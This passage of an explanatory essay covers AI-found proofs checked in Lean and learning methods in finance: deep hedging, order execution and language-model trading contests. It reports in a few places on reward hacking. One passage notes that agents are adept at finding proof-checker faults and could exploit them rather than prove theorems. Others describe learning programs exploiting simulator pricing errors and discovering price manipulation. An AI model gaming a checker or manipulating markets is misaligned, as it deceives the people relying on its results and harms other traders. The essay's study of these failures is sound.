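AlphaProof is therefore a direct descendant of AlphaZero, while o1 and R1 are general language models trained with a simpler kind of reinforcement learning. The main results of 2026 came mostly from the second group. In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians had checked the proof, and Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model.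 That summer, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI used an early version of its next major model to solve ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. He noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. One result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, gives sharper estimates of how many primes lie below a given number. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof.

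Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture holds that waves, which can focus very sharply, cannot stay that way for long. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension. OpenAI's system found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang, 2026), says the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. Like n! + 1, that equation would not have been on any list of options.

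The same announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also with a Lean version. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with problem size, and hundreds of papers relied on that assumption.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, strictly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

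OpenAI and Anthropic have described these models in much less detail than DeepMind described AlphaProof, so it's unclear how much Lean contributed to their training. But Lean was clearly valuable after training, for checking their proofs.

### What the checker guarantees

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checker checked all of it in under 28 minutes. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge also tried to produce a human-readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it unreadable. Reading it at a page a minute without stopping would take nearly six months.

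A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a particular statement, but people still have to make sure it is the statement they meant. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A careless Lean version allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

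Xena also found that in about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Three papers from the same release that had no Lean code contained a sign error, and OpenAI's repository now lists them as retracted. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the papers also argue that there are infinitely many.

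The checker itself can have faults, and De Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very good at finding them. A program trained with rewards for accepted proofs could learn to exploit a fault instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes that he had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. He nevertheless supervised Claude in writing a new checker and a formal proof that the checking method is sound.

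The Lean and Mathlib communities checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis for both kinds of error (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined, and ran it through several independent checkers, including Breitner's. They declared full confidence in the result.

### Why cheap checking matters

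Game-playing AI methods can therefore work even when the options are unlimited. AlphaGo's original design required a fixed list of moves, and language models removed that requirement by learning from human writing which moves are plausible. Their suggestions don't have to be right very often, provided that someone can check them easily and reliably.

A program that tries more options needs a more reliable checker. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, and each check takes a second. A thousand processors could check a million attempts in about 17 minutes. But if the checker accepted one in every thousand bad proofs, it would approve about 1,000 of them along with the good one, and nobody would know which one was correct.

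The same approach suits software, because engineers can state what a program should do and ask for a proof that it does. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software. He expects language models to take over much of this work, because it hardly matters what a proof looks like once the statement is correct.

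A language model can also suggest a new trading strategy or treaty clause, but no program can certify that it will work. Past prices may be a poor guide to future ones, and a government may have to make an offer to find out whether its rival will accept. Success in mathematics addresses the objection about open-ended options, but not the objections about hidden information and scarce data, because every fact that a proof needs is available and AlphaProof could practise on 80 million problems. Mathematics also has no opponent or changing rules. A theorem remains true after everyone learns its proof, whereas a profitable trading strategy may stop working once competitors discover it.

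## Hedging and order execution: training in simulated markets

Some work in finance does not require outguessing a competitor. A bank that has sold an option wants to protect itself against the payout, and a pension fund that has decided to buy a million shares wants to buy them cheaply. These tasks resemble a game more closely than most of finance does, because each decision is a number, such as how many shares to hold, and the score is an amount of money. But nobody knows the rules for how prices will move or how they will respond to a trading program's own orders, so someone has to build a simulated market for the program to practise in.

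### What deep hedging tries to achieve

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. If the fixed price is $100 and the share ends at $110, the seller of the option owes $10. If the share ends below $100, the seller owes nothing. Sellers can hedge, or offset this risk, by holding some of the shares, which gain value as the likely payout grows.

Traders usually start hedging an option with the Black–Scholes formula of 1973, which gives the number of shares to hold for each option, known as its delta. The formula assumes that trading is continuous and costs nothing and that volatility never changes, so traders adjust its answers by hand. *Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Gonon and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a neural network to choose the holdings instead.

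The network chooses a holding δₖ on each trading date k. If Sₖ is the share price on that date, the seller's final result is

p + Σ δₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − C(δ) − Z

Here p is the price the buyer paid for the option, the sum is the gain or loss on the shares, C(δ) is the total cost of trading them, and Z is the payout. Training looks for the holdings that minimise

ρ(Σ δₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − C(δ) − Z)

The risk measure ρ turns the range of possible results into one number, the amount of cash that would make the position acceptable to the seller. A common choice is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%.

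In an invented example, a share costs $100, and the option expires after a single price change. The option's seller pays a 1% fee to buy shares and no fee to sell them. The results exclude the price of the option.

| Final share price | Chance | Payout | Result with no shares | Result with half a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 25% | $10 | −$10.00 | −$5.50 |
| $100 | 50% | $0 | $0 | −$0.50 |
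| $90 | 25% | $0 | $0 | −$5.50 |
| Average | | | −$2.50 | −$3.00 |
| Average of the worst quarter | | | −$10.00 | −$5.50 |

A seller who cares only about the average should hold no shares and charge at least $2.50 for the option, while one who cares about the worst quarter of cases should hold half a share and charge at least $5.50. Each is right by their own measure, so the score is clear only after someone has chosen the measure, ρ.

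Buehler and colleagues tested the method in a simulated market where volatility changes at random. The share price started at 100, and the network could trade once a day for 30 days. The option would cost 1.69 if continuous, perfect hedging were possible. A seller who set the price based on the worst half of cases would charge 1.94, and one who used the worst 1% would charge 3.49. For the worst half of cases, the network hedged about as well as the formula derived from the simulator's equations, although it was trained only on sample prices.

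That result checks the method, but a network isn't needed where a formula works. Networks are more useful when trading has costs, which make exact solutions very hard to find. Theory predicts that small trading costs raise an option's price in proportion to the two-thirds power of the cost, so multiplying the cost by eight multiplies the price increase by four. The network reproduced this pattern in a market where theorists had already proved it, and produced nearly the same pattern in a more complicated market that lacked a proof.

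Deep hedging is simpler than AlphaGo because it has no search and no opponent. In its basic form, the simulated prices do not depend on what the network does, so the program can calculate how a slightly larger holding on any day would have changed the final result and adjust the network accordingly. AlphaGo's REINFORCE training had no such information about individual moves.

### Too little history

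Ten years of daily prices amount to about 2,500 observations, enough for about 83 separate periods of 30 trading days. In one experiment, Buehler and colleagues trained a network for 200,000 steps on batches of 256 simulated periods, about 51 million periods in all.

A simulator for options also has to produce hundreds of prices a day that are consistent with one another. For example, the right to buy a share at $100 can never be worth less than the right to buy it at $105. According to *Quant of the year*, a profile of Buehler on the trade website Risk.net, JPMorgan's team built a generator that first compresses the option market's state into a few numbers. It then uses a signature, a mathematical tool that works with fairly small amounts of data, to summarise how these numbers change over time. A neural network generates new histories with similar features.

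The generator provides ample practice but no new evidence about real markets. In Go, every extra game of self-play follows the true rules and can reveal something new about the game. Extra months of generated prices reflect only the designers' assumptions and what the generator learned from one decade of real prices. If that decade contained no long period of high inflation, the system will probably learn little about such periods from the generated data.

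### Profits that exist only in the simulator

Suppose a generator makes a small mistake, charging $3.00 for the right to buy an asset at $100 and $3.10 for the right to buy it at $105. A program can buy the first option, sell the second and keep 10 cents without risk, because the option it owns always pays at least as much as the one it sold. Trading a million of each brings in $100,000, still without risk, so the largest trade the simulator allows will score best under even the most cautious risk measure. Buehler and colleagues point out that without a limit on trade size, the objective has no best value. A pricing error of a few cents can then affect what the network learns more than everything the designers got right.

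Some false profits do carry risk, which makes them harder to spot. A network trained on years of rising share prices will learn that shares rise. Even with nothing to hedge, it "will start selling puts and buying delta", Buehler says in *Hans Buehler on the data science behind deep hedging*. A put is the right to sell at a fixed price, so its seller collects a fee and pays out if the market falls far enough. Buying delta means betting that the market will rise. Both trades would have lost heavily in 2022.

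Buehler treats the upward trend, or drift, as an estimation error. With a typical annual volatility of 20%, the average annual return estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, nearly as large as the return investors usually hope for. The same data give a much better estimate of volatility, which matters more for hedging.

Drift does harm even when the network is hedging an option. The network then learns a mixture of a hedge and a bet, as *Deep Hedging: Learning Risk-Neutral Implied Volatility Dynamics* (2021) explains, and its owner cannot easily tell the two apart. *Deep Hedging: Learning to Remove the Drift* (2021) corrects this by keeping the simulated histories but changing how much weight each one gets.

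Suppose a share at $100 rises to $110 in 60% of the simulated price histories and falls to $90 in the rest. Its average final price is $102, so buying it earns $2 on average. If the rises and falls are weighted equally, the average is $100 and the profit disappears. If trading costs $1 a share, weighting the rises at 55% is enough, because the average gain is then $1, which only covers the cost. One way to find suitable weights is to train a network with nothing to hedge, so that it learns only to exploit the drift, and then give less weight to the histories in which it did well.

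Reweighting the histories cannot fix the 10-cent mistake, because that trade makes money in every history and therefore makes money on average under any weights. The designers have to remove such errors from the generator itself. Reweighting also cannot add a kind of crash that appears in none of the histories.

### Deep hedging in use

JPMorgan has used a program called Flow Trader since 2018 to hedge ordinary options on the S&P 500 and Euro Stoxx share indexes. By the time of Risk.net's profile for its 2022 awards, machines quoted and hedged 70% of the bank's trading in the Euro Stoxx options, and traders only glanced at the instructions before the orders went out. But Flow Trader relies on statistical regression, so its success is little evidence of whether learning in a simulator works.

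The neural network came later and was used more narrowly. In October 2021 JPMorgan began testing it on cliquets, options whose terms reset on a series of dates. At first the network traded only with another desk inside the bank, which hedged in the real market. *JP Morgan's deep hedging reaches cliquets*, a later Risk.net report, says that the system went live for Euro Stoxx cliquets and that the S&P 500 was next, although Buehler had left the bank.

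The published figures for savings and accuracy are weak evidence because they are best cases from analyses and tests, not averages from live trading. Beacon Platform, a software company, estimated that data-driven hedging of commodities could cut trading costs by up to 80% and hedging errors by up to 90%. A project led by IBM reported accuracy gains of up to 30% for shares. Buehler cautioned that JPMorgan's good internal results had not yet been tested on new data.

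In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) provides a more informative test using real S&P 500 option prices. The trader in this test owns a call option and protects it by betting against the index. For each year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained a network on data that ended two years earlier, used the year in between to select the best version, and then compared it with a Black–Scholes hedge updated daily. The network's score depended only on its daily losses.

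By that score, the network did significantly better than Black–Scholes in five of the nine years and significantly worse in one, 2022. The other three showed no clear difference. Zernikov set trading costs to zero, which isolates what the network learned, but those costs are the main reason to use a network.

The network's bet against the index was usually smaller than the Black–Scholes hedge. When share prices fall, traders tend to expect more volatility, which raises the value of options and partly offsets the owner's loss, so the Black–Scholes hedge is often too large. In 2022 the index fell by about 20%, but this offset was unusually small. On days when both the index and the option lost value, the network's hedge recovered 92% of the average loss, compared with 101% for Black–Scholes.

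The losses of 2022 came from a correction that had worked in most earlier years, not from a fundamental limit on hedging, since an old formula handled the same market. Zernikov also replaced each network with a short formula fitted to its decisions. The fitted formulas kept much of the advantage over Black–Scholes and failed in the same conditions, so a larger network would probably not have helped. Records of more markets like that of 2022 might have helped, but nobody can produce them on demand.

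### How an order moves the price

Hedging programs usually trade amounts that are small compared with the market, but a fund that wants to buy a million shares may have to account for its own effect on the price, known as market impact.

Suppose sellers are offering 1,000 shares at $10.00, another 1,000 at $10.01 and another 1,000 at $10.02. Somebody who buys 2,500 at once uses up the first two offers and half of the third. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) explains that other traders then respond to the purchase, which may move the price further. To limit this effect, large investors split an order into many small ones, but spreading them over a longer time increases the risk that the price moves against them for some other reason.

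Recorded data cannot show how traders would have reacted to a program's orders. If a program buys 2,500 shares at 10:00 in a replay of last Tuesday, the price at 10:01 will be the same as it was that day without the purchase. If the recording includes all the offers, the simulator can at least fill the order at the prices of the offers it uses up, but the other traders' later orders will still be the ones they placed last Tuesday.

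Researchers have measured the average reaction from records of large orders. They find that it roughly follows a square-root law:

I = c · σ · √(Q / V)

I is the relative change in price from the start of the order to the end, σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the order size, V is the daily trading volume, and c is a constant. The table assumes c is 1 and daily volatility is 2%. If the price follows the same curve while the order is being filled, the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final change.

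| Order as a share of daily volume | Price change by the end | Average extra cost | Cost in a simple replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0 |
| 4% | 0.40% | 0.27% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.42% | 0 |

For a share with $100 million of trading a day, the smallest of these orders would cost about $1,300 and the largest about $42,000. The largest order is ten times the size of the smallest but costs 32 times as much. Training on a simple replay would give a program no incentive to split the largest order.

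There is good evidence for the square root itself, which is a power of 0.5. Earlier studies listed in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) found powers of 0.5 in London, 0.6 in the United States and 0.7 in Spain. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) found that the power stays close to 0.5 across stocks in Tokyo, where researchers could follow individual traders' orders.

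The constant is less certain. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) gives a usual range of 0.5 to 1. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) estimates 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. That study reconstructed the large orders from anonymous records, so its estimate is less direct. With a constant of 0.34, the largest order in the table would move the price by 0.21% instead of 0.63%. A program trained with the wrong constant would trade too slowly or too fast.

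The law also has a limited range. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that it holds when an order is a small enough share of the volume and traders execute it neither very fast nor very slowly. A fund that must sell everything within an hour, perhaps in a panic, may be well outside that range.

Funds often buy because they expect the price to rise, so some of the rise after a purchase might have happened without it. A simulator's estimate of an order's effect should include only the price change that the order caused. The Tokyo research supports the view that orders move prices regardless of what the buyer knows, but a bank could test this more directly by placing some orders at random times.

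### Programs that execute orders

*RL-Exec* (2025) credits Yuriy Nevmyvaka, Yi Feng and Michael Kearns with showing in 2006 that a reinforcement learning program that could see the current offers did better than a fixed trading schedule on historical share data. Many later simulators use oversimplified prices or leave out measured market impact, according to *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026).

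Abbade and Costa show how much this can change what a program learns. They trained trading programs on the shares of the NASDAQ 100 index, first with a flat fee of 0.1% and then with costs that grew with the size of the order. With the flat fee, one program replaced 19% of its portfolio a day and paid $200,000 a day in costs. With impact included, it replaced 1% a day and paid $8,000. Its total return in the test fell only from 22% to 18%, so most of the extra trading had achieved little. The effect on returns varied between programs, and some did better when they trained with impact. These tests used a linear cost formula, not the square root.

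Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, found that a learning program could discover rounds of buying and selling that were profitable only because of the formula their simulated market used to turn orders into price changes. In a real market, such trading could be illegal as well as unprofitable, so a designer who adds such a formula to make a simulator more realistic also has to check that nobody can profit by exploiting it.

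*RL-Exec* adds an impact model to replays of Bitcoin trading. Its program sold Bitcoin at a lower cost than two standard schedules, one of which sells equal amounts at equal intervals. All three were tested with the same data, fees and impact model, but the size of the advantage depends on whether that model is right. A simulated market can instead consist of many trading programs that respond to each other, so that impact arises without a formula. The designers must make all those programs behave like real traders, which is hard.

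Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes another difficulty in training a program to reach a target holding by the end of the day, using short-term price forecasts to choose when to trade. The firm trained the program in a simulator built from historical data. One learning algorithm, which reused old experience to save data, produced a policy whose actions changed abruptly when conditions changed slightly, probably because it had memorised noise. Another, which learned only from fresh trials, produced a smoother policy that earned more, and adding a memory improved it further. All three versions beat a simple hand-written rule in the simulator, although they did not always complete the order.

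Banks already use machine-learning programs to execute live orders. JPMorgan introduced one called LOXM for European shares in 2017, and the Royal Bank of Canada introduced Aiden, which uses deep reinforcement learning, in 2020. Clients use both commercial products, but that does not show how much money the products save them.

This is one of the easiest claims about AI in finance to check, however, because a broker can assign orders at random to the old program or the new one. Suppose chance price movements typically raise or lower the cost of an order by 1%, and the new program saves 0.02%. The broker would need about 20,000 orders in each group before the saving was twice its standard error. A large broker can collect that many fairly quickly, while a fund that places one order a week would need about 770 years. The broker's records would also show how real traders react to its orders,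 which it could use to correct the simulator. Market impact is therefore mostly an implementation barrier for a large broker.

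## Trading for profit: noise, scarce evidence and rivals who adapt

A broker can test a new program by randomly assigning orders to it. Beating the market is harder, because the result depends mostly on unpredictable price movements and other traders are looking for the same opportunities. At least two groups of game-AI researchers have tried.

### DeepTick and EquiLibre

In December 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, DeepMind met BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to discuss using AI for trading. The two companies considered a project called DeepTick, but DeepMind later continued alone, with more than 20 researchers and engineers. Former employees told journalists in 2025 that markets had proved difficult even for AI. The programs sometimes beat the market in simulations, but Hassabis gave the work low priority and it gradually ended. Its end doesn't show that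 the methods failed, because the low priority could have ended it even if they worked.

Martin Schmid and Matej Moravčík, who co-authored DeepStack, left DeepMind and founded EquiLibre in Prague with a colleague, Rudolf Kadlec. None of the three had worked in finance, according to Tower Research Capital's *Ex-DeepMind Trio Bring Algos, AI Poker Prowess to Tower Research*. Tower, a New York trading firm, gives EquiLibre's programs access to the exchanges. Stanislavova (2026), in *EquiLibre Technologies Raises Series A at €438M Valuation*, reports that the company has about 25 staff and that its agents trade billions of dollars a day in American shares. SiliconANGLE's *AI stock trading startup EquiLibre raises funding at a $500M+ valuation* (2026) puts the trading volume at billions a month.

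EquiLibre also says that it has never had a losing month. It has not published performance data or the method behind that claim, so outsiders do not know its profits, its costs or how much money it puts at risk. Its trading volume does not reveal these figures. A firm that trades $2 billion a day makes $200,000 if it keeps 0.01% of that amount and loses $20,000 if it loses 0.001%.

It is also unclear how much of the poker method the company still uses. SiliconANGLE reports that the founders carried over self-play from DeepStack, whereas Stanislavova describes training on historical and live market data. Schmid told UK Forum, Charles University's magazine, that the company trains its neural network with algorithms similar to those it used for poker. The main difference, he said, is that "in games, there's much less noise".

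Poker also involves plenty of luck, but the odds of the cards never change. A poker program can play millions of practice hands until the luck averages out, while a trading program has only one market history to learn from.

### How long it takes to rule out luck

Traders usually measure a record by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A fund that beats the risk-free rate by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual ratio of 0.5. Over T years, the standard error of the estimated ratio is about 1/√T, provided that returns in different periods are independent. A strategy with a true ratio of S therefore finishes, on average, S√T standard errors above zero. It reaches two standard errors after

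T = (2 / S)² years

The table also shows the chance of 18 profitable months in a row, if monthly returns are independent and follow a normal distribution.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Time to reach two standard errors | Chance of 18 straight gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 0.003% |
| 1 | 4 years | 0.02% |
| 3 | 5 months | 2.1% |
| 5 | 2 months | 25% |
| 6 | 6 weeks | 46.5% |

A ratio of 0.5 is respectable. The economists Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Lasse Pedersen calculated only 0.79 for Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, over about four decades. Even after 16 years, half of all strategies with a true ratio of 0.5 would fall short of two standard errors, and it takes about 32 years to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

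SiliconANGLE reports that EquiLibre's agents launched in 2025, so they had been running for at most 18 months by the end of June 2026. A strategy equally likely to gain or lose each month would have a 1 in 262,144 chance of 18 straight gains. If the claim is true, ordinary luck is a very poor explanation, and the Sharpe ratio is probably well above 3.

But such records existed before AlphaGo. Virtu Financial, a high-speed trading firm, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days since the start of 2009. So even if EquiLibre's record is accurate, it does not show that methods from poker produced it.

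Steady gains can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a strategy earns 1% in 98% of months and loses 60% in the other 2%, as a seller of insurance against crashes might. It loses 0.22% a month on average, yet it has a 70% chance of gaining 18 months in a row. Only data on the positions EquiLibre holds could rule out such a risk.

Results from simulations deserve more suspicion, because researchers can try many strategies on the same past data. With a ten-year backtest, the standard error of the ratio is 0.32. The best of 1,000 independent, worthless strategies will typically show a ratio near 1, about 3.2 standard errors above zero and twice the true ratio of the respectable strategy in the table's first row. With a million worthless strategies, the best would show a ratio of about 1.5.

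A learning program that adjusts its weights to increase profits on past data is also searching through strategies, and nobody can easily count how many it has effectively tried. More computing power let Go programs play more games and improve, but in trading it lets researchers test more strategies against the same ten years of data, which makes a false discovery more likely. Researchers can guard against this by testing the best strategy on unused data, but that data is no longer fresh if they then revise the strategy and test it again. DeepTick's occasional wins in simulation are therefore weak evidence without a count of the losses and the versions tried.

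### Why fast traders have more evidence

Suppose a program makes N independent trades a year, and its average profit per trade is 1% of the standard deviation of profit per trade. Its expected annual profit grows in proportion to N, but the standard deviation of annual profit grows only with √N, so its annual Sharpe ratio (the first divided by the second) is 0.01 × √N. That ratio is 5 for a program that makes 1,000 trades a day for 250 days, and 0.035 for one that trades once a month.

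Both traders need 40,000 trades before their average result is two standard errors above zero. The fast trader makes that many in 40 days, while the slow trader would take about 3,300 years. The slow trader can succeed only with a much larger advantage on each trade, and would still have few results to learn from.

Recording prices more often does not help the slow trader estimate a share's average growth rate, which over ten years depends only on the first and last prices. Trading more shares helps, but the benefit is limited because shares tend to rise and fall together. If the results of 500 positions have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, they carry about as much information as 10 independent positions (500 / (1 + 499 × 0.1)).

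Fast trading is difficult because each gain is tiny. A share with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves by about 0.1% in a minute. An advantage worth 1% of that movement brings in $10 on a $1 million trade, and fees or market impact can easily cost more.

For short-horizon trading, then, scarce data is mostly an implementation barrier, since a firm with good access to an exchange can collect what it needs. At long horizons, more computing power would not produce another decade of prices, and the market may change before enough evidence accumulates. If an opportunity with a ratio of 0.5 lasts eight years, it will typically be gone before anyone can distinguish it from luck. This is close to a fundamental limit on what anyone can learn from price records alone. Investors have other evidence, such as a company's accounts and products, and a program that could read these well would not have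 to rely on past prices.

### Contests between language models

Language models can read company news, and since 2025 several organisers have let them trade. In the best known contest, Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies on a real exchange. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models traded without human help and received only numerical data. Ross reports in *Zero alpha* that they chose among six assets every three minutes.

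The first season ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 finished with $4,126 to $5,799, and the six together lost about 30% of their money. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* that language models do not handle numerical time series very well.

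*Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* describes how eight models then traded American shares from 20 November, again with $10,000 each. The news site Aigazine reported that Grok 4.20 won, gaining 12% in two weeks. Shortly after the official end on 3 December, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the only two models to profit in the first season, were down by about 40%. The markets and some model versions had changed, but one would also expect a reversal this large if luck had decided much of the first ranking.

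Other organisers tested more models or ran their tests for longer. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared 21 models, and *When Agents Trade* (2025) reported on the first two months of a contest called Agent Market Arena. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested six models on American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies. Because live trading days are scarce, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replayed three periods of market history so that each model could trade them several times.

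| Test | Models | Length | Approximate standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 6 | Just over two weeks | 5 |
| Alpha Arena, second contest | 8 | Two weeks | 5 |
| *LiveTradeBench* | 21 | 50 days | More than 2 |
| *When Agents Trade* | Several | Two months | 2.4 |
| Wang | 6, in 91 runs | 217 to 253 trading days per run | 1 |

A two-week contest could not reliably distinguish a worthless trader from one with a ratio of 5. In May, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported the financial blogger Jim Moran's view that most of these experiments were too short and noisy for firm conclusions. Azhang, whose company was preparing another season, said that simply giving a language model money to trade is "not a thing yet". Forecasting contests face the same problem. *Foresight Arena* (2026) calculates that detecting the small differences from the market consensus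 that it simulated would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions.

Wang's replay is the most informative of these tests. It covers the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Every five trading days, each model saw prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large companies and could buy or sell their shares. The models ranged from a small open model to mid-sized commercial ones, so the results do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

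Two runs of the same model, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026 the gap between the best and worst models was only 8.7 points. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, which is the part of a return not explained by movements in the whole market and in broad groups of shares. In the median run, those movements accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random company in the same sector. The models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where chance would give 50.

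The models tended to buy the companies with the most positive news, but the news scores had almost no relation to returns over the next five days. In tests with two models, removing the headlines did not reduce their earnings. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the models.

Wang also shows how a backtest can produce false profits. One rule bought a company's shares after a headline reported good results and bet against the shares after bad results. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, because it could trade at that day's closing price on news that came out in the evening. When it had to wait until the next morning, it lost 0.07% per trade.

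Backtests of language models can also leak future information, because the models' training data may describe the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero. A trading program that has memorised 2022 can therefore do well in a 2022 backtest without any skill, whereas a Go program that has memorised old games still has to win new ones.

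These models were not trained through self-play or on trading profits, so the contests do not test AlphaGo's method. But they show that general knowledge and the ability to read the news have not been enough, at least for small and mid-sized models.

### What happens when rivals find the same opportunity

Investors as a group own the whole market, so before costs, one investor can earn more than the market's return only if another earns less. A particular trader can still beat the market, but it is uncertain for how long.

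In 2016 the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published ways of predicting American share returns. Profits were 26% lower than in the original study in the period between the end of its data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop includes the effect of lucky findings, such as the best performer among 1,000 worthless strategies. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who learned of the strategies and used them.

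Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz had explained in 1980 why some profit must remain. Information costs money to collect. If prices already reflected all of it, nobody could recover that cost, so traders would stop collecting information and prices would no longer reflect it. In their model, traders keep paying for information until those who have it are no better off, after costs, than those who do not. At that point, the share of the information that prices fail to reveal is

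(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here a is the traders' risk aversion, c is the cost of the information, and n is the ratio of the asset's variation that the information predicts to the variation it leaves unpredictable. If ac is 0.05 and n is 1, about 10.5% of the information is missing from prices. If better AI halves the cost, only 5.1% is missing. Once everyone has the cheaper technology, prices are more accurate and traders have less left to find. Schmid made a related point to UK Forum, saying that a trader's lasting profits come from removing market inefficiencies. Removing an inefficiency also removes the opportunity to profit from it.

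Catching up with rivals can be costly in high-speed trading. When news changes an asset's value, the first firm to react can trade at an old price before the firm offering that price withdraws it. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm must pay for more speed or lose to a faster one, but when all of them pay, competition eliminates the profits and the costs remain. Researchers who studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange found that such races are frequent, account for a substantial share of trading and last only microseconds, which is too short for a search like AlphaGo's.

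Exchanges can also change the rules. The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, and some European venues collect orders for a short interval and then execute them together, so that arriving slightly earlier gives no advantage. A program that had learned to win by speed would lose its advantage as soon as an exchange adopted such a rule.

An opportunity can also be too small for a trader's money. Suppose a forecast is worth 0.30% per trade in a share with a daily trading volume of $100 million and a daily volatility of 2%. The square-root law of market impact, with a constant of 1, gives these results:

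| Size of order | Average impact cost | Profit after impact |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.13% | $1,667 |
| $2.25 million | 0.20% | $2,250 |
| $4 million | 0.27% | $1,333 |
| $5.06 million | 0.30% | About zero |

The most profitable order always loses two-thirds of the forecast's value to market impact. A forecast twice as good would justify an order four times as large and earn eight times the profit, but for any given forecast, putting more money into the order eventually reduces the profit. More computing power could improve a forecast without enlarging the market.

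Capacity limits do not rule out very large profits. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund used statistical models of prices to earn an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the trading firm. The firm limits the fund's size by paying out profits and does not accept outside investors. Medallion's success over three decades shows that rivals do not always compete away an advantage quickly, even when they know that somebody has found one.

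### Programs that learn not to compete

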